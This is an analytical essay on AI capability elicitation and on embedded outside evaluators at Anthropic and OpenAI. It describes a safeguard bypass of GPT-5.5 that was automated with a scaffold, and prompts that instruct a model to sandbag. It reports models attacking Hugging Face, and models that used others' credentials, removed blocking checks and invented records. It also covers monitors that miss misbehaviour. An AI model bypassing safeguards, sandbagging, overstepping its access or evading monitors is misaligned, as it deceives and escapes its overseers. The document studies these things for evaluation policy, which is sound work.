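A new team adds little if it uses the same prompts and software as the team it replaced. The fifth proposal is to pay for independent research on elicitation, which would give every tester better methods. Much of this research needs only the access that any customer can buy from a developer.

### Why testers stop at the same score

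Testers mostly use the same public methods. They read the same papers on prompting, copy the token limit from the last published test and download the same scaffold. A scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, returns the results and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. If a popular scaffold lacks something the model needs, the teams using it will report roughly the same low score.

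The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers get from a model and the score the best methods would get. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody knows the best methods. But when someone finds a better method, the old gap must have been at least as large as the improvement in score.

Developers sometimes already know the better method. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In July 2026, OpenAI explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on it. The official scaffold kept discarding the model's reasoning and cut off the oldest part of long conversations, whereas OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to work from a summary when a conversation gets too long. Restoring those two features tripled the score.

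ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that carries the model's reasoning forward. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, reports a larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95% with its own scaffold. This result is less certain because it is a vendor's own claim and the two scores may not come from the same games.

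OpenAI had a clear interest in correcting a score that made its model look weak, but a company has less reason to volunteer settings that make its model look better at hacking. OpenAI now sends testers helpful guidance on getting the most out of its models, but testers can't check whether it is complete. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to bring out more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

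### A hacking contest with a $7,500 prize

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tried opening elicitation to anyone. They began from two cases where testers had badly underestimated models. Meta had reported a 5% success rate on one class of memory attack, and a Google team raised it to 100% with straightforward changes to the scaffold. On the Intercode hacking exercises, the published figure for GPT-4o was at most 40%, and Palisade researchers reached 92% after five weeks' work.

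In March 2025 Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, held a 48-hour contest for AI agents and human teams with 20 challenges. Teams scored by finding a string of text hidden in each challenge. Every challenge could be solved on a team's own computer, which made it easier for AI teams to enter. The organisers set the difficulty by testing their own agent on older challenges, and expected AI to solve about half.

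Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best agent came 20th among 403 registered teams. A week later some of the agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a contest with more than 8,000 human teams and 62 challenges.

| Agent | How its makers built it | First contest, of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A startup's own scaffold, about 500 hours of work | 19 | 20 |
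| imperturbable | One person's adaptation of existing scaffolds, 17 hours | 19 | – |
| Palisade Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent with a prompt for hacking contests | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade's earlier design | 14 | 2 |

Palisade would have underestimated AI in both contests if it had tested alone with its earlier design. In Cyber Apocalypse, about two thirds of the challenges required agents to work on a remote machine, and Palisade hadn't built its agents for that. CAI solved 20 challenges, which put it ahead of roughly nine in ten human teams. A tester who saw only Palisade's results would have blamed the models for a limit of Palisade's software.

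The contest ranked whole agents, so it can't separate the effect of a better scaffold from that of a better underlying model. The first contest was also too easy to show which of the four leading agents was best.

Petrov and Volkov call $7,500 a low price for what they learned, but that figure leaves out the entrants' labour. At $50 an hour, CAI's 500 hours alone would have cost $25,000. Palisade invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools and none accepted, although one uninvited startup entered. Prizes therefore seem a cheap supplement to paid research but a poor replacement for it. They also suit hacking better than other dangers, because anyone can check whether an entrant has found a hidden string, while nobody could responsibly run an open contest in making pathogens.

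### More tokens and more attempts

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it work longer. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how many tokens agents need for a task with how long a skilled person would take. Agents need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. When a test caps tokens, agents therefore fail the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

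Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's hacking tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimates the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly two hours to fourteen. Progress among models released over the previous year looked about 60% faster at the higher limit. Testers who copied the lower limit would all have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

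The extra tokens are not very expensive. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that a run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. But success rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

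In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues checked whether this holds outside hacking. They ran six models on five other benchmarks with one simple scaffold, far higher limits than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual limit and new limit, in tokens | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
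|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

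The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scores in the last column are also generous, because a task counts as solved if any submitted answer was correct. That is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less fair for advice on a dangerous experiment, where the person asking may not be able to tell the right answer from nine wrong ones.

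Advice on elicitation also goes out of date. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt, but newer models gained less from it. On FrontierMath, the three newest models all did worse with the split, so a tester following the best advice of 2025 would have underrated them.

### How much does the scaffold matter?

Studies of scaffolds disagree more than studies of token limits. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of everyday research tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest of the three Claude models gained the most from structured scaffolds on these tasks. GPT-5.5's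 scores differed by only about six points.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

METR (2026) found almost no benefit from replacing its two general scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have spent years developing, although people had suggested those agents must do better. Neither Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code nor GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex did significantly better than with METR's own scaffolds. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that success differed little between scaffolds, by at most eight points for the same model, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task.

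These results are compatible if improving a scaffold helps most when it lacks something basic. The large gains came from letting a model keep its reasoning or reach a remote machine, while METR compared scaffolds that were already sound. Independent research would then be most valuable for finding what a standard scaffold lacks, and further refinement would bring small gains.

Scaffolds with similar scores can still succeed at different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 programming problems. The best solved 147 and the other four between 102 and 119. At least one of them solved 184, and all five solved the same 52. If their failures had been unrelated, the five together would have solved about 275, so their failures overlap considerably. Some of the 116 problems that none of them solved are probably beyond GPT-4o with any scaffold.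 Some of the 37 that the best scaffold missed but another solved may be due to chance, since a second run of the best scaffold would also have solved a few new ones.

### Practising on open models

Anyone with an account can study prompts, scaffolds and token limits. Fine-tuning and white-box methods need deeper access, which anyone can get with an open-weight model. A researcher can download the model, hide an ability in it, try different ways of recovering that ability and publish the one that works. Because the researcher knows what the model is hiding, they can tell whether a method failed or there was nothing to find. Most of the experiments on fine-tuning and hidden behaviour were done this way. A tester who gets one week of fine-tuning access to a closed model can then use a published method instead of spending the week developing one.

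The elicitation method may not work on the new model, though. Steering, for instance, depends on settings that a tester would have to find again for each closed model.

Researchers also sometimes hide a model's abilities with only a prompt. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the sandbagging model was told in its prompt that it was being tested for dangerous knowledge, that too much competence would get it shut down, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible. A method that overrides such an instruction might not work on a model that learned to hold back during training.

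*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring how dangerous open models become without their safeguards, has similar limits, which its makers acknowledge. They tested two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with fairly weak safeguards. They estimated danger indirectly, by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability on harmless ones. The gap grew with model size in both families, but the makers say two families are too few to generalize from.

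Techniques can fail to carry over between tasks even on one model. In a contest run by ARC Prize (2026), one prize-winning entrant added components to an official template for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, but got the best result with all of them turned off. Results on the public games had not reliably predicted the official score.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty without giving outsiders access. They could hide a harmless ability in a closed model, run the published method on it and report how much of the ability the method recovered. Testers would learn from a few such reports which methods are worth using in their week of access.

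Open-weight models may also become less useful for elicitation research. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025), a later paper from Palisade, recommends restricting releases of open weights. Researchers would keep the models they already have, but if companies stopped releasing stronger ones, methods developed on the old ones would become less relevant to the closed models that testers worry about.

### Better and more alike

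A published technique makes every tester better, but it also makes them more alike. Suppose new research halves the shared miss in the invented example, from 30% to 15%, and all four API testers adopt it. If each still misses a seventh of the other dangers, together they miss 0.15 + 0.85 × (1/7)⁴, or about 15%. Their joint all-clear is then worth 2.73 bits instead of 1.74, without any of them needing deeper access.

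| API testers | Chance that all miss | Weight of an all-clear | Chance of danger after it, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with the old methods | 30% | 1.74 bits | 7.0% |
| One with the new method | 27% | 1.88 bits | 6.4% |
| Four with the new method | 15% | 2.73 bits | 3.6% |
| Four who use the new method and drop their own | 25% | 2.00 bits | 5.9% |

One tester with the better method provides slightly more evidence than four without it. The extra three testers also add more to the first one's all-clear, 0.85 bits compared with 0.42 before. A larger share of what each tester misses is now due to individual mistakes, which another tester can catch.

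The last row shows what happens if testers stop using their own methods. It assumes that a tenth of all dangers could be found only because each team worked differently, and that nobody looks for them once everyone runs the same software. Most of the gain then disappears. All the figures are assumptions. Research could halve the shared miss, barely change it or, for an ability like M's that no prompt brings out, do nothing until a tester can fine-tune the model.

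Testers who use the same agent software are all affected by its faults. When METR ran GPT-5 with Codex, the model often finished by writing a short report to a user who wasn't there, offering to continue the work. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes kept to its plan after the last step had shown that the solution was poor. If every tester used only these agents, all of them would underrate the models on tasks where such habits matter. OpenAI's request for a Codex baseline avoids this problem only if testers also try other agents.

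Testers may soon stop writing their own scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a model receives a random 2% of a benchmark, builds a scaffold to raise another model's score, and refines it until the gains level off. This could give small organisations good scaffolds at little cost. But if they all use the same strong model as the builder, all their tests will share its blind spots. Using different builder models or different sample tasks would be an easy precaution.

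### Who pays for the research

Philanthropists pay for much of the independent elicitation research. METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR's total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth, because donors often pay commitments over several years. The new money will fund risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems, investigations of incidents and studies of what AI agents can do on their own. METR doesn't say how much will go to elicitation.

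METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier grant of about $38 million for a project with the research organisation RAND, of which METR's share was about $17 million. METR also lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute as supporters, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies but accepts a significant quantity of free tokens from them.

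Governments pay directly for research done by their own institutes, such as UK AISI's work on token limits, which the institute says it is sharing with partners abroad. *GPT-5 at CTFs* urges governments to fund the evaluation and elicitation of existing models instead of spending the billions it would take to build their own.

Companies and investors also fund evaluation work. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, raised $40 million in August 2026, according to CNBC. Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models from inside Anthropic, though it thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Funding from developers raises conflicts of interest. OpenAI calls elicitation an open research area that needs more investment and says it is studying how the choice of scaffold changes results.

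The $71 million is more than 9,000 times Palisade's prize pool. Research can also be very cheap. Starace, who works independently, completed 5,907 test runs for the study of scaffolds. A fund that gave independent researchers a few thousand dollars each in model credits could probably support many such studies for the price of one large grant. It would also spread the work among people with different habits, whereas others tend to adopt the methods of a single large organisation.

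### What it costs developers, and when to hold back

Credits are the most direct cost to developers. Trying 30 versions of a scaffold on the 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts each, would take 10,650 runs. At UK AISI's average cost per run, that is about $107,000, a small sum for a developer. Researchers who work on models already released can also avoid the busy weeks before a launch, and much of what they learn should carry over to the next model.

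Developers also give up an advantage when they share their methods. A scaffold that helps a model finish more hacking exercises will often make it better at ordinary office work, and competitors can copy it. Starace found that a simple design that writes a plan and then carries it out made Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaper and more accurate on the harder tasks. Published elicitation research therefore also gives product teams useful findings for free, which can speed up the progress that testers are trying to keep up with.

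Independent elicitation research can also help criminals. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way past the safeguards and used Codex to build a scaffold that applied the method automatically at every turn. The method worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Anyone with the scaffold could have used it until OpenAI fixed the vulnerability.

Software security researchers usually handle this problem by telling the company about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Elicitation researchers could similarly give a new technique to developers and vetted testers some months before everyone else. The case for delay is strongest when the technique is a ready-made method for bypassing a closed model's safeguards, because the developer can repair them in the meantime. It is weaker for open models, because their developers can't repair copies that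 others have already downloaded.

Delaying publication of simple techniques achieves little. A competent attacker will think of giving the model more tokens, and one person needed only 17 hours to build an agent that equalled the best in Palisade's first contest. The delay would mostly keep such findings from testers outside the vetted group. At the pace at which Anthropic released models in the summer of 2026, those testers would use outdated methods on about four new models during a three-month delay. Only the vetted teams would benefit from a secret technique, and their methods would grow more alike while no outside researcher could check the technique for faults.

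Researchers could often publish their findings without releasing their tools. For example, UK AISI can report that a limit of 2.5 million tokens hides most of a model's range, and include the supporting curves, without releasing the scaffold that defeats a safeguard. Every tester then knows to raise the limit, but each still has to build their own software to defeat the safeguard.

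## What have developers set up, and what still ties their testers together?

Better elicitation methods only help testers who have enough access to a model to use them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders work inside their companies for weeks or months, with some of the access that employees have. These embedded evaluators can get deeper access, more time and more information at the same time.

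Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need to work inside AI companies. The trouble that led OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A model might also do the most harm inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Whether anyone notices depends on the company's monitoring, which testers cannot examine through an API. The argument holds even though Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

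### Anthropic's three tiers

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Anthropic is also developing three tiers of access, described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

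| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Their findings, without approval, apart from redactions they can dispute in public | – |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in tier 2 | METR |

The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the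 architecture is withheld because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. METR may then say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

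SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, and Faculty is to run model evaluations, attack the models and check whether they behave as intended. By mid-October, however, Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

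Anthropic compares embedding to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, he said, while six people will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that six people can't audit the whole company, though they can study a few questions in depth. The comparison is also weak because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave.

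### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi quotes the announcement at length, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part.

| Assessor | Question | Length | Publication |
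|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Four months, with six people | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | – | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks, and perhaps eight more in early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
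| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show during training? | – | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, so the model can learn to cheat when cheating scores well. METR can sample copies of the model saved during the run, read records of what it did, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

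Apollo will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert OpenAI's control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

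Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but the public may never learn what an employee mentioned if the records hold no trace of it.

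Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

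Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, formerly the company's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". The published terms support the researchers' main point, though as former employees they may have a grievance. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were fair, remaining employees may now hesitate to volunteer information to Apollo.

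OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Starting small is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and needing permission for each new conversation falls short of that.

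OpenAI's arrangement has improved most in the time it gives outside evaluators. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to the magazine Mother Jones, or at most 18 working days between them. Apollo's team will have roughly 500 working days.

### What deeper access has produced so far

The embedded teams had only just started by late 2026, but METR had already done related work with both companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic gave them over about 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

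Their conclusion went beyond the developer's own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. Part of the evidence came from models Anthropic hadn't released, so an outsider working only with released models could have missed it.

Other people can't easily check the result. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up would help other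 companies go faster, which would make the risk worse. That is a serious reason, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. He also said this assessment was separate from the embedded programme, whose redaction rules are narrower.

METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of it. Twenty-nine teams that analysed the same football data reached different answers, so a second team might well interpret Anthropic's data differently. That team would only need to see the data and report whether it agreed, not publish the data.

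Earlier work counts against the fear that a tester who depends on a developer's goodwill will go easy on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic later gave METR its deepest access. This is one case, and a tester with less standing might have lost its next contract, but outsiders should be able to deliver results like this.

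Other developers have offered less, or have said less about what they offer. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting METR test internal models for its pilot risk report in early 2026. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over it. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord of September 2026, which commits companies to outside assessment but leaves participation voluntary.

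The Future of Life Institute's July comparison, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), rated Anthropic best overall and OpenAI best on risk assessment, partly for the diversity of its outside testing. OpenAI had the widest range of testers before the embedded programmes began, but Anthropic now lets a single tester see the most.

### One assessor for each question

OpenAI's four assessors have different skills and methods, as the proposal to assign methods recommends, but they also answer different questions. If Transluce wrongly judges a set of alignment tests adequate, no other assessor is responsible for catching the mistake. SecureBio is in the same position on biological weapons at Anthropic, except that Anthropic's own staff and the government institutes may test for the same danger.

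Some of the assessors' work at OpenAI overlaps. METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour that arises in training, and Goodfire may see traces of it in the model's activations. If METR finds that the model often hid its mistakes during the large run, that would cast doubt on Apollo's claim about training incentives. Transluce's review also matters for Apollo's second claim, because failing to provoke subversion is weak evidence if the tests are poor. Nobody has said how the assessors will compare findings, and their separate confidentiality agreements could make it difficult.

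Doubling up takes time from the questions, and whether it is worth it depends on how alike the teams are. Suppose two teams have two questions to cover. A team that spends all its time on one question misses 30% of the problems, and a team that splits its time misses 45% on each. If each team takes one question, 30% of problems go unfound. If both teams cover both questions, the share that both miss is

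0.45² + ρ × 0.45 × 0.55

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With unrelated misses this comes to 20%, much better than dividing the work. At 0.64, the correlation between the two API testers in the earlier example, it comes to 36%, which is worse. The two plans are equal at a correlation of about 0.39. All the miss rates are invented, but the calculation shows when a single assessor per question is defensible: when the available teams are much alike, or when halving their time would cripple them.

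METR mostly measures what agents can do and Apollo looks for deception, so the two may well be different enough. OpenAI already gives both material from training, so asking them to judge the same claim (for example, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use) would add little security risk. Each should write its answer before seeing the other's.

### Choosing the testers and paying them

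Developers still choose their outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases also approves individual team members. Some approval is unavoidable, because a company has to know who is reading its training records. But if it can reject someone without giving a reason, it can also keep out a researcher for past criticism. Both companies would tend to choose organisations with a record of careful behaviour and good relations, which could make the testers more alike even if nobody intends it.

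As a result, METR now evaluates AI for four developers. It is working inside Anthropic, is assessing OpenAI's largest training run, and has tested internal models from Google and Meta. It has also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring and three weeks attacking OpenAI's, the second time with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR can therefore compare companies in a way that a newcomer couldn't, but any blind spot in its methods would affect its work for all four.

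Anthropic tries to limit the confidentiality problem by isolating the embedded team, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what it is doing. This makes leaks less likely and gives Anthropic two METR groups that don't exchange information. The groups still share an employer, training and habits, and in financial auditing a new partner at the same firm changed the work much less than a new firm did. Concentrating evaluation work at METR also makes it a more attractive target for attackers. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

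Testers' financial ties to developers vary. METR accepts access and tokens from AI companies but no payment. Developers have still had a say in the wording of some of its shorter reports. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Both arrangements date from this year and are weaker than the terms of METR's embedded work at Anthropic.

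Accenture has the closest business tie. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive losing one client, which gives its independence some protection, but the people running the joint business would have reason to regret a damaging report.

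Goodfire's independence is also open to doubt. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, to help them improve their models, which makes it closer to a specialist contractor than to an auditor. Its work may be very useful without being independent evidence for the public.

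Apollo's tie to OpenAI is intellectual. It has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training meant to prevent scheming, and will now judge whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion. Because of that earlier work, Apollo knows the subject better than almost anyone, but it might also be slow to doubt a method it helped examine.

The field is also small. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. People who write standards together probably have similar ideas about which risks come first, though their collaboration is no sign of bias. The proposal calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Cooling-off periods would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of experts,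 since the people who best understand how a training run can go wrong have often worked on one.

### When the analysts are language models

More access gives evaluators more material than they can read themselves. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", and that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. An embedded team of six will face the same problem for months.

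If different assessors use the same model as an analyst, it can make the same mistake for all of them. In the joint exercise by government AI institutes, the model judges were more lenient than people in most of the languages tested. Model judges from different companies can therefore err in the same direction, and copies of one model presumably do so more often.

Suppose a training run leaves 10,000 transcripts, and in 20 of them the model quietly sabotages its task. If four teams all use the same analyst model to read every transcript, and the analyst mistakes this kind of sabotage for ordinary clumsiness, all four will miss it. If people on each team also read 200 transcripts chosen at random, each team has a 33% chance of reading at least one of the 20, and the four together have about an 80% chance. At half an hour each, 200 transcripts would take one person two and a half weeks, or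 a team of six a few days.

People can overlook sabotage in a transcript they have opened, so 80% is the ceiling for this plan. The analyst model reads every transcript, so it easily beats human sampling for faults it recognises. Teams should probably use both methods, and draw their samples separately so that they don't read the same 200 transcripts.

Using a different analyst model would also help, but confidentiality makes this difficult. Anthropic is very unlikely to let METR send Anthropic's training records to an OpenAI model, and the same is true in reverse. An evaluator inside a company will therefore most likely use that company's models to examine each other. The analyst model would then share weaknesses with the model it examines, and could conceivably judge it too leniently. An open model running on the developer's servers could do the analysis without sending anything outside,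 but the quality would be somewhat lower.

Testers can also share errors that come from the material they are given. METR will receive OpenAI's monitoring records, and Apollo will receive its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring in October. An assessor who starts from the flagged cases will also miss whatever the monitors missed, so METR is right to plan its own searches and elicitation experiments on the training run. OpenAI says that finding failures its monitors missed is part of the purpose.

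OpenAI also runs its own auditor agents, which alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacements for lost records. Transluce, which is judging OpenAI's alignment tests, could usefully run a different agent on the same models to see whether it finds the same faults.

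### Who should decide who gets access?

Leaving the choice to developers is fast. Anthropic had evaluators in place 33 days after Amodei's essay, and no legislature works that quickly. Developers also know which systems exist and which secrets would do damage if leaked. But a company can narrow what it promised, as OpenAI did, or drop a tester, as Anthropic did when it left UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1. It also has little reason to pay a second assessor to find what the first one missed.

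Governments could require access by law, apply the same terms to every company and test against classified information. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical expertise, capacity and agility to do it alone. Politics can also interfere, since a government that assigns access can withhold it from another government's testers, as the White House reportedly sought to do with UK AISI in September. The Trump administration has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but at least one developer is asking for rules. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on what he thinks AI legislation needs to include, according to thezvi in *AI #197*.

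With a pooled fund, an independent board would choose the testers instead of the companies that pay for them. Each developer would contribute, perhaps in proportion to its computing power. At a guess of $400,000 per person per year, four teams of six at each of six developers would cost about $58 million a year. That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone expects to spend on safety each year under its arrangement with Accenture. The board could also assign two dissimilar teams to the same question, which developers have little reason to do.

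The fund would control money but not access to models, so a developer that disliked the board's choice could still refuse access on security grounds, unless a law or a binding contract prevented it. Contributions from developers might also give them influence over who sits on the board. With a single board, testers might start writing proposals to suit its preferences. Reserving part of the money for newcomers, or splitting the fund between two boards, would limit that tendency.

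Brundage and colleagues recommend another institution, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. This nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor. Under such terms, OpenAI would have to justify offering one assessor four months and public reports, and another six weeks and silence about internal models.

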